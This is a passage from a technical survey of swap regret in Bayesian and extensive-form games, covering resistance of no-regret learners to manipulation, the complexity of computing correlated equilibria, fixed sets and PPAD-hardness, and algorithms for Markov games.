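Mansour and colleagues found a game between the two conditions by computer search. The learner has two types with two actions each. It earns 1 for each type whose action matches a target that depends on the opponent's action. Play runs through four equal phases:

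| Phase | Learner's plan | Target | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.12 |

Replacing the plan "2, 2" with "1, 1" would gain 2 in each round of the last phase, so the polytope swap regret is at least $T/2$. The linear swap regret is zero because each type matches its target in three of the four phases, and no rule based on only one type's recommendation does better.

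The opponent averages 0.7575 per round, only about 2 per cent more than the 0.74 it would earn from its best commitment, an equal mix of its third and fourth actions. The example proves that low linear swap regret does not always prevent an opponent from earning more than its best commitment would. But the learner follows the schedule by construction, so the example does not prove that an opponent could lead the Farina–Pipis algorithm into the same pattern.

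Mansour and colleagues conjectured that low polytope swap regret is also necessary to prevent exploitation. Rubinstein and Zhao proved this for Bayesian games in which no type has negligible probability. However, the opponent that exploits the learner in their proof may need more actions than the original opponent had. They also give a learner with high polytope swap regret that no opponent with the original number of actions can exploit.

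The known way to keep polytope swap regret low is to run a swap-regret algorithm over all plans. With 20 types and two actions, there are again about a million of them.

### Untruthful swap regret

*Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm for linear swap regret in Bayesian games, using a notion called untruthful swap regret. In a deviation, a player of type $\theta$ reports type $\psi(\theta)$, receives the recommendation for the reported type, and then chooses an action by a rule that depends on the true type and the recommendation.

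In Bayesian games, these are exactly the linear deviations, because each type moves once and so can ask the mediator of Zhang and colleagues only one question. A random mixture of these deviations is a matrix $Q$ that satisfies Zhang and colleagues' flow constraints.

Mansour and colleagues had also let types copy one another, but their method solves a system of quadratic equations in every round, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for this. Fujii's deviations are linear in the strategy, so an eigenvector computation finds the fixed point. The algorithm splits the choice of $Q$ among small external-regret learners. For each type, one learner chooses which type's recommendation to ask for, and others choose what to play after each possible answer. The player with 20 cards needs 820 learners, one for each state in the graph of Zhang and colleagues.

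With $|\Theta|$ types, $|A|$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the leading term of the regret is of order

$$
\sqrt{T\,\max\{\log|\Theta|,\;|A|\log|A|\}},
$$

and Fujii proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the player with 20 cards, constants aside, about 300 rounds bring average regret down to 0.1. The general bound of Farina and Pipis, with payoffs on the same scale, needs about 700,000.

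When all players learn this way, the record of play approaches a communication equilibrium, in which players report their types to a mediator. It approaches only those equilibria that a mediator could produce by drawing everyone's plans before learning any types. For example, learners cannot reach the equilibrium from the second section in which the mediator tells a player the result of a coin toss that the player did not see.

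### Profile swap regret

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* settles exactly which regret a learner must keep low against one opponent. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) start from the average product of the two players' strategies,

$$
\varphi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\,y_t^{\top}.
$$

Payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so $\varphi$ determines what both players earned. Many other histories have the same $\varphi$. Profile swap regret picks the history in which the learner responded best:

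$$
T\cdot\min\;\sum_k\lambda_k\Big(\max_{x^*}u_L(x^*,y_{(k)})-u_L(x_{(k)},y_{(k)})\Big)
\quad\text{over all}\quad \varphi=\sum_k\lambda_k\,x_{(k)}y_{(k)}^{\top},
$$

where $u_L$ is the learner's payoff and the weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The regret is zero exactly when the record could have come from a learner who always played a best response.

An algorithm resists manipulation by every opponent if and only if its profile swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. If the regret is zero, $\varphi$ is a mixture of best-response pairs. The opponent's payoff is linear in $\varphi$, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best such pair, which is the Stackelberg value. Conversely, if $\varphi$ lies outside the set of these mixtures, a hyperplane separates it from the set, and the hyperplane's coefficients are the payoffs of an opponent who profits from manipulation.

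Profile swap regret is at least the linear swap regret and at most the polytope swap regret, and it can differ from each by an amount proportional to $T$. The upper bound holds because the definition of polytope swap regret splits the learner's strategy separately in each round, while that of profile swap regret allows rearranging the record of all rounds together.

#### Keeping it low without being able to measure it

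Computing how far a given record of play is from zero profile swap regret is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, because a fast method would also compute the Stackelberg value. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that, for a game given as a payoff table, this value can be computed by solving one linear program per learner action. In Bayesian games, Mansour and colleagues proved that even approximating the Stackelberg value within some constant factor is NP-hard.

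A learner can nevertheless keep the regret low, using the semi-separation method of Daskalakis and colleagues. In each round it holds a function $g(x,y)$, linear in each strategy up to a constant, which serves as a test of the record. A valid test is at most 0 on every best-response pair. The learner computes the strategy $x$ that makes the largest value of $g(x,y)$ over all $y$ as small as possible:

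1. If that value is at most 0, the learner plays $x$, and the test cannot come out positive in this round whatever the opponent does.
2. Otherwise some $y^*$ makes $g(x,y^*)$ positive for every $x$, including the best response to $y^*$. So $g$ is not a valid test, and the best response supplies an inequality that cuts it off.

Each round takes polynomial time. If both strategy sets are scaled to fit inside a unit ball, the opponent's average payoff exceeds the Stackelberg value by at most order $\sqrt{d_Ld_O/T}$, where $d_L$ and $d_O$ are the dimensions of the learner's and opponent's strategy sets.

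#### The equilibria it leads to

If both players have zero profile swap regret, the record of play is a profile correlated equilibrium. Every NFCE yields one, but some profile correlated equilibria give payoffs that no NFCE can. In such a case, each player could explain the record by a mediator whose advice that player should follow, but no single mediator could produce the record with advice that both players should follow.

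This gap disappears if one player's strategies are just probability distributions over a list of actions, as in a Bayesian game where only the other player has private information. Learning then finds the outcome of an NFCE in polynomial time. Finding the best profile correlated equilibrium is still hard, because the problem includes computing a Stackelberg value when one player is indifferent between all outcomes.

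These results cover two players. For finite games with several learners and one opponent, *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs independent no-swap-regret algorithms that the opponent cannot manipulate jointly.

### Linear swap regret as a safeguard

When a learner has low linear swap regret, the record of play satisfies the learner's half of the LCE conditions. In the long run, the opponent can therefore earn at most its best payoff under any distribution that satisfies them. In a Bayesian game, this limit is at most the average of the opponent's Stackelberg values against each type separately. In the pricing game, that average is 3/8, but the true limit is 1/4.

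Low profile swap regret gives the remaining protection against a strategic opponent, but to achieve it the learner must know the opponent's strategy set and see the opponent's full strategy after every round. The algorithms for linear swap regret need only the learner's own payoff vector. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner with only this feedback must keep polytope swap regret low to be protected in every game where it has the same strategy set.

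One can define profile swap regret on payoff vectors alone, and the $d\sqrt T$ algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues bounds that version too. Keeping this payoff-based regret low protects the learner from manipulation when the payoff vector reveals the opponent's strategy. When different opponent strategies produce the same payoff vector, the payoff-based regret can be smaller than the true profile swap regret, and the learner may then be open to manipulation without being able to tell from its own payoffs.

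## What full swap regret costs in extensive-form games

A player with no linear swap regret can still miss gains that depend on two recommendations at once. In the game that Farina and Pipis found by computer search, player 1 profits by playing B1 whenever the recommended plan contains A1 or B1. In terms of the plan's sequence-form entries, the rule for the new move is

$$
x'[B1]=x[B1]+x[A1]\,x[B2].
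$$

The product makes the rule quadratic, so no matrix can express it. Full swap regret also covers such rules, with products of any number of entries. When learners keep their full swap regret low, their play approaches an NFCE.

### When the fixed point is hard to find

The reduction of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks makes the learner play a fixed point of some deviation in every round. Finding the fixed point of a linear deviation means solving linear equations. A quadratic deviation, once extended continuously to mixed strategies, still has a fixed point, but finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) proves that achieving low regret against quadratic deviations is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for a learner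 that must output a single strategy vector in each round.

A learner that outputs a distribution over plans avoids this obstacle. Payoffs are linear in the plan's vector, so the learner only needs the average plan to stay the same when the deviation acts on it. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution with this property a fixed point in expectation, and it is easy to find. Start with any plan $x_1$, apply the deviation $\phi$ repeatedly to get $x_2,x_3,\dots$, and play one of the first $L$ plans at random. Then

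$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)-x\big]=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(x_{\ell+1}-x_\ell\big)=\frac{x_{L+1}-x_1}{L},
$$

because all the terms in between cancel. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a hundred applications keep the error to at most 0.01 per round. (If $\phi$ returns a mixed strategy, the learner replaces it with a distribution over plans that has the same average and continues from there.)

The same averaging fixes power iteration. When a deviation swaps two moves, power iteration can alternate forever between a strategy and its reverse, but their average is an even split, which the swap leaves unchanged.

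Hazan and Kale's theorem that low Φ-regret requires finding fixed points applies only to learners that output a single vector. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to learners that output distributions, which must find fixed points in expectation.

### Several mediators

The other half of the reduction needs a manageable description of the deviations. Zhang and colleagues give the player $k$ mediators, each of which she can question at any time. One mediator gives exactly the linear deviations, which correspond to questioning it along a single path of the decision tree. With two, player 1 in the computer-search example can ask one about A and the other about B, and then carry out the quadratic rule. If the decision tree has $N$ leaves, $N$ mediators give every swap.

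The algorithm reaches average regret $\varepsilon$ against these deviations in $N^{O(k)}/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The player with 20 cards shows how quickly the cost grows with $k$. For each card she holds, she chooses which cards' recommendations to ask about, hears the answers, and then bets or folds. Written as a tree, her choices have the following numbers of decision points:

| Questions allowed | Decision points |
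|---|---|
| 1 | 820 |
| 2 | 31,220 |
| 3 | 1,125,620 |

With three questions, the decision points already outnumber her 1,048,576 plans. The approach is therefore useful when $k$ is small or the tree is large.

Zhang and colleagues also treat deviations whose entries are polynomials of degree $k$ in the plan's entries. In a Bayesian game with two actions, at most $2k^3$ questions are enough to carry out any such deviation. That allows 16 questions for a quadratic rule, although the one above needs only two. On a general tree of depth $d$ with two moves at each decision, the number of mediators grows as $(kd)^3$, so the bound is polynomial only when both the degree and the depth stay fixed.

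A 2025 algorithm by Zhang, Anagnostides, Tewolde and others removed the depth from the exponent. According to *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* by Anagnostides and colleagues, it handles any deviations that are linear in a given list of polynomially many features. For polynomials of degree $k$ in $d$ variables, the list has $d^{O(k)}$ features. The algorithm also finds the corresponding equilibria in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when payoffs are linear in each player's strategy.

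### Learners that move at different speeds

Two groups (Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich; Peng and Rubinstein) found a way to handle all swaps at once by running several external-regret learners that update at different rates.

Suppose there are three learners and $M=250$. The slow learner keeps each strategy for 62,500 rounds and chooses a strategy 250 times in all. The middle learner keeps each strategy for 250 rounds and restarts whenever the slow learner changes strategy. The fast learner changes strategy every round and restarts whenever the middle learner changes strategy. In each round, the player picks one of the three learners at random and uses its current strategy.

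Suppose that a swap replaces the slow learner's strategy $s$ with $\phi(s)$. While the slow learner stays at $s$, the replacement is also fixed. The middle learner starts afresh for exactly those rounds and has low external regret against every fixed strategy, so it earns at least as much as $\phi(s)$, up to a small error $\varepsilon'$. Swapping the slow learner's strategies therefore gains at most what the middle learner earns minus what the slow learner earns, plus $\varepsilon'$. The same argument compares the middle learner with the fast one. There is no faster learner to compare with the fast one, so we bound the gain from swapping its strategies by 1 per round minus what it earns. When we add up the three bounds, the learners' earnings cancel except for the slow learner's, which is subtracted. Each learner is in use a third of the time, so the average swap regret is at most $1/3+\varepsilon'$.

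With $h$ learners, the method takes $M^h$ rounds and guarantees average swap regret of at most $1/h+\varepsilon'$, where $M$ is the number of steps after which one learner's average external regret falls to $\varepsilon'$. A swap regret target of $\varepsilon$ requires $h \ge 1/\varepsilon$, so the method takes about $N^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds on a strategy space of dimension $N$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

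For a target of 0.5, three learners with $\varepsilon'=1/6$ suffice. The standard multiplicative-weights bound then requires $M=18\ln(\text{number of plans})$, which is 250 for 20 cards. A target of 0.1 takes 12 learners with $\varepsilon'=1/60$. The table compares the resulting number of rounds with the number for Blum and Mansour's method applied to plans, ignoring the constants in their bound.

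| Cards | Target swap regret | Learners at different speeds | Blum and Mansour on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 16 million | 58 million |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.9 billion | $3.5\times10^{32}$ |
| 20 | 0.1 | $6\times10^{52}$ | 1.5 billion |
| 100 | 0.1 | $1.4\times10^{61}$ | $9\times10^{33}$ |

The new method is far faster than earlier ones on a large tree when a crude approximation is enough, but far slower when the error target is strict. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game. This gave the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for NFCE on trees. But average swap regret falls only as $1/\log T$, so halving the error roughly squares the number of rounds.

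### An exponential lower bound

Every algorithm so far pays exponentially, either in the size of the tree or in $1/\varepsilon$. Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2024, in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, that no learner can avoid this. On some trees with $m$ nodes, average swap regret $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$
\exp\!\Big(\Omega\big(\min\{m^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\big)\Big)
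$$

rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues include the result in their 2026 paper. The bound holds even against an adversary that fixes its whole sequence of payoffs in advance and never reacts to the learner.

Because the exponents are small, this lower bound is about very large games. For a tree with a million nodes, $m^{1/14}$ is about 2.7, so the formula gives no useful number. The bound rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in both $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$, which linear swap regret has.

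The lower bound also has consequences for forecasting. Foster and Vohra showed that calibrated forecasts lead to correlated equilibrium. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, a later paper by Fishelson, Golowich, Mohri and Schneider combined that result with the lower bound to prove that calibrating high-dimensional forecasts can take exponentially many rounds.

### Fixed sets

A centralized algorithm might still find an NFCE quickly without simulating learners. Complexity theorists usually show that a search problem of this kind is hard by reducing the search for a fixed point of a continuous function to it. However, the established proofs of PPAD-hardness do not work for problems whose solutions form a convex set, as correlated equilibria do.

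*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) avoids the obstacle by using a weaker kind of fixed point. A fixed set of a function $f$ is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the values that $f$ takes on the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle.

For example, let $f(x)=4x-1.5$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with its values clipped to stay between 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The points 0.4 and 0.6 form a fixed set because $f$ sends them to 0.1 and 0.9, and both points lie between those values.

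The link to equilibria is a game of imitation. One player picks $x$ and loses $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ and loses $(y-f(x))^2$. The first player tries to match the second, who tries to match $f(x)$. Suppose the mediator draws the recommendations with these probabilities:

| | $y=0.3$ | $y=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0.4$ | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| $x=0.6$ | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A player with a quadratic loss does best by choosing the average of the target. If the first player is told to play 0.4, they expect $y$ to average $\tfrac34(0.3)+\tfrac14(0.7)=0.4$, so obeying is best. If the second player is told to play 0.3, they expect $f(x)$ to average $\tfrac34(0.1)+\tfrac14(0.9)=0.3$, so obeying is again best. The other two cases are symmetric, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and the first player's recommendations form the fixed set $\{0.4,0.6\}$. In any correlated equilibrium of this game, the first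 player's recommendations form a fixed set of $f$, so an algorithm that finds correlated equilibria would also find fixed sets.

### Recovering a fixed point from a fixed set

It remains to show that fixed sets are hard to find, even though 0.4 and 0.6 are not near any fixed point of $f$. The trick is to slow the function down. Let

$$
f_\alpha(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x),
$$

which moves each point only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $f(x)$ and has the same fixed points as $f$. The proof stacks several copies with different values of $\alpha$ into one function with more coordinates. A fixed set of the stacked function must then use the same averaging weights in every copy.

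The example shows why this helps. With $\alpha=1$, the point 0.4 is 5/8 of 0.1 plus 3/8 of 0.9, and 0.6 has the weights reversed. If we add a copy with $\alpha=1/2$, where the two points are at $a$ and $b$, the same weights require $a-b=\tfrac14\big(f_{1/2}(a)-f_{1/2}(b)\big)$. But $f_{1/2}$ stretches distances by a factor of at most 2.5, so $|a-b|\le 0.625\,|a-b|$. So the two points coincide at a fixed point of $f$.

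For larger sets, the proof treats the weights as the transition probabilities of a random walk on the points. The walk's position becomes less predictable over time, but its entropy, which measures this uncertainty, can never exceed $\log k$ when there are $k$ points. Among many time scales, the entropy must therefore hardly grow between some two neighbouring ones. In the copy whose speed fits between them, the points barely move during the shorter walk, and the longer walk does not spread out much further. The positions the longer walk reaches therefore lie close together, so $f$ shifts them all by nearly the same amount. Since the walk stays within a bounded region, its average shift over a long time must be close to zero, so at least one of the points is nearly fixed.

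The number of copies grows only logarithmically with the number of points allowed, so for every constant $C$ there is a constant $c$ such that finding a fixed set of at most $d^C$ points with accuracy $d^{-c}$ in $d$ dimensions is PPAD-hard. The same holds for finding correlated equilibria that mix at most $d^C$ joint strategies, even with two players and quadratic payoffs. An earlier version of the *Complexity* paper linked the difficulty only to that of finding fixed points of contractions, which may well be easier.

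The theorem about fixed sets needs its limit on the number of points. Without it, one can start anywhere, apply $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times, and take all the points visited. These points form a fixed set with accuracy $\varepsilon$, by the same cancellation as in a fixed point in expectation. The hard cases require a set too small for this method to reach the required accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to much longer lists if the algorithm can sample from them quickly, but the required accuracy then rises with the length of the list.

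### Linear payoffs on polytopes

In a game tree, a player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, so it cannot include a quadratic loss. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore move the quadratic term into the strategy set. The player chooses an extra number $t$ and incurs a loss of $t$ instead of $x^2$, and linear constraints keep $t$ at or above a piecewise-linear approximation to $x^2$. With $m$ further variables and a similar number of constraints, the approximation has $2^m$ pieces and an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. Ten variables give 1,024 pieces and an error below one four-millionth.

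The payoffs must also be linear in each player's strategy separately, which rules out products such as $x\cdot x$. Extra players therefore earn more the closer their strategies are to $x$, and each factor of a product uses a different player's copy of $x$. The number of players stays constant.

The result covers games in which every strategy set is a polytope with an explicit list of inequalities. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium with a list of at most $N^C$ joint strategies, where $N$ is the length of the game's description, is PPAD-hard in two settings:

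- when the accuracy must be exponentially fine in a polynomial of $N$;
- when the accuracy is $N^{-c}$ for some constant $c$, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds.

The conjecture concerns circuits whose gates add, compare and copy numbers between 0 and 1, and which may contain loops. Finding values that satisfy every gate up to a small constant error is PPAD-hard, and the conjecture is that this remains true even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed it in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) for games where all but a few players have little reason to deviate. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) states the circuit version and proves it equivalent to one with simpler gates.

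The proof needs the conjecture because the error of a fixed point is averaged over all coordinates, and each coordinate is one gate of a circuit. A constant average error allows a few gates to be completely wrong. Getting every gate right requires an average error of about $1/d$, and the number of slowed-down copies then grows as $d^2$. Since each copy is slower than the last by a constant factor or more, the equilibrium must then be exponentially accurate. If some gates may fail, a constant average error is enough and the number of copies stays logarithmic.

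In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof of the required theorem, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Anagnostides and colleagues still state the second result conditionally. Neither result settles the question for game trees, because the construction's polytopes are not sequence-form polytopes.

### An exact NFCE within PPAD

Cheval and colleagues proved in November 2026 that finding an exact NFCE of a game tree is in PPAD, for any number of players with perfect recall. The problem is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table, which is PPAD-complete. They derived their results interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

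The starting point is that every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE in which the recommendations are independent. An exact Nash equilibrium can require irrational probabilities when there are three or more players, but an approximate one does not, and Etessami proved in 2021 that finding it is in PPAD even at exponentially fine accuracy. Cheval and colleagues turn such an approximation into an exact NFCE:

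1. They compute an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises separately at each information set.
2. They rewrite each player's strategy as a mixture of a few plans. If player $i$ has $d_i$ free probabilities in its strategy, $d_i+1$ plans are enough.
3. They combine the players' mixtures into a short list of joint plans. Taking every combination would make the list exponential in the number of players, so they add one player at a time and, after each addition, solve a linear program that drops superfluous combinations without changing any player's gain from any deviation.
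4. They keep this list of joint plans and solve another linear program for new probabilities that leave no player any gain at all.

If two players have 20 cards each, each player has 20 free probabilities, and the list has at most $1+2\cdot20\cdot21=841$ entries. There are about a trillion combinations of their plans.

For a given list, let $t$ be the smallest value to which the mediator can reduce the largest gain from a deviation. The last step works because $t$ is either zero or at least some tiny number $\eta$ that one can calculate in advance. This gap exists because $t$ is the optimum of a linear program whose coefficients are fractions with bounded denominators, so $t$ is also a fraction with a bounded denominator. If the approximate equilibrium has an error below $\eta$, then $t$ must be zero. In the example with 841 joint plans, $\eta$ is below $10^{-2400}$ even before counting the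 denominators of the chance probabilities. A number of that size still has only polynomially many binary digits, which is all that Etessami's result requires.

### Hardness with a short list

Cheval and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for two players when the equilibrium may mix only about as many joint plans as their algorithm needs, a number quadratic in the size of the tree.

The construction starts from a two-player game given as an $r\times r$ table, for which finding a Nash equilibrium with error $1/r$ is PPAD-hard. In the new game, a public coin decides whether the players play the table or a matching game in which each picks one of $m$ labels. Player 1 wins the matching game if the labels agree, and player 2 wins otherwise. The players choose their labels one binary digit at a time and stop at the first disagreement, which keeps the tree to about $6m$ nodes.

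If player 1 could infer anything about player 2's label from her whole plan, she would pick the most likely label and win more than $1/m$ of the time. Player 2 would likewise avoid any label he knew player 1 was likely to pick. So in every NFCE, a player who has seen their whole plan still considers all of the opponent's labels equally likely. The mediator therefore needs at least $m^2$ joint plans for the matching game alone.

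If the limit is only slightly above $m^2$, almost no room remains for correlation between the moves in the table game. The mutual information between those moves, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is at most $\log(\kappa/m^2)$ for a limit of $\kappa$ joint plans. The players' separate probabilities for the table game are then a Nash equilibrium with error at most

$$
\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(\kappa/m^2)} .
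$$

For a table with $r=10$, Cheval and colleagues set $m=8{,}192$. The tree has 49,259 nodes and the limit is $8{,}201^2$, about 0.2 per cent above $m^2$. The error is then at most 0.033, below the required 0.1.

The argument depends on a tight limit on the list's length. If the limit were $2m^2$, the bound on the error would be 0.59, which is useless. The theorem therefore covers only particular quadratic limits, one based on the number of free probabilities in the players' strategies and another on the number of nodes. The polytope result of Anagnostides and colleagues covers every polynomial limit, but not on trees. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether finding any NFCE is PPAD-hard when the list may be longer, and no later paper appears to have settled this by early December 2026.

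### Markov games with few players

One family of games with exponentially many plans does have an efficient algorithm. In a Markov game, the players observe a common state, move simultaneously, collect a payoff and pass to a new state that depends on their moves. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, find an approximate NFCE of such a game in time

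$$
S\,(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)},
$$

up to a factor for the number of digits in the input, with $S$ states, $H$ stages, $n$ players and at most $A$ actions each. When the number of players is fixed, this is polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

Solving the last stage first and working backwards fails for NFCE. Suppose player 1 can stop and earn 5/4, or enter a second stage where both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they earn 2 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they earn 1 and 2. Otherwise they earn nothing. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether both play Bach or both play Stravinsky is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage. Player 1 earns 3/2 on average from it, so working backwards leads to the advice to enter. But in an NFCE player 1 sees the whole plan in advance. When the plan contains Stravinsky, player 1 would earn only 1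 by entering and does better by stopping.

Anagnostides and colleagues use a narrower kind of equilibrium at each state, in which a player who obeys expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation is. Recommending Bach every time qualifies, with a payoff of 2 for player 1, and so does recommending Stravinsky every time, with a payoff of 1. The coin toss does not qualify, because player 1's expected payoff depends on which recommendation comes up. The algorithm draws the recommendations for different states independently, so a player who knows the whole plan learns almost nothing from it about the value of reaching any state, and working backwards is valid again.

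To find such an equilibrium at one state, the algorithm tries every combination of constant payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 values per player, so the algorithm solves about 10,000 linear programs for two players and over 100 million for four.

The dependence on the number of players is probably unavoidable for methods of this kind. If the recommendations for different states must be independent, finding an approximate NFCE is PPAD-hard when there are many players, even with only two stages. It is also PPAD-hard with three players if the approximation error must be exponentially small.

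The algorithm can solve the rest of the game from each state separately because every player sees the state. With private information, the right play at one information set depends on what happens at others. Even for two players, nobody knows whether an approximate NFCE of a general extensive-form game can be found in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$.
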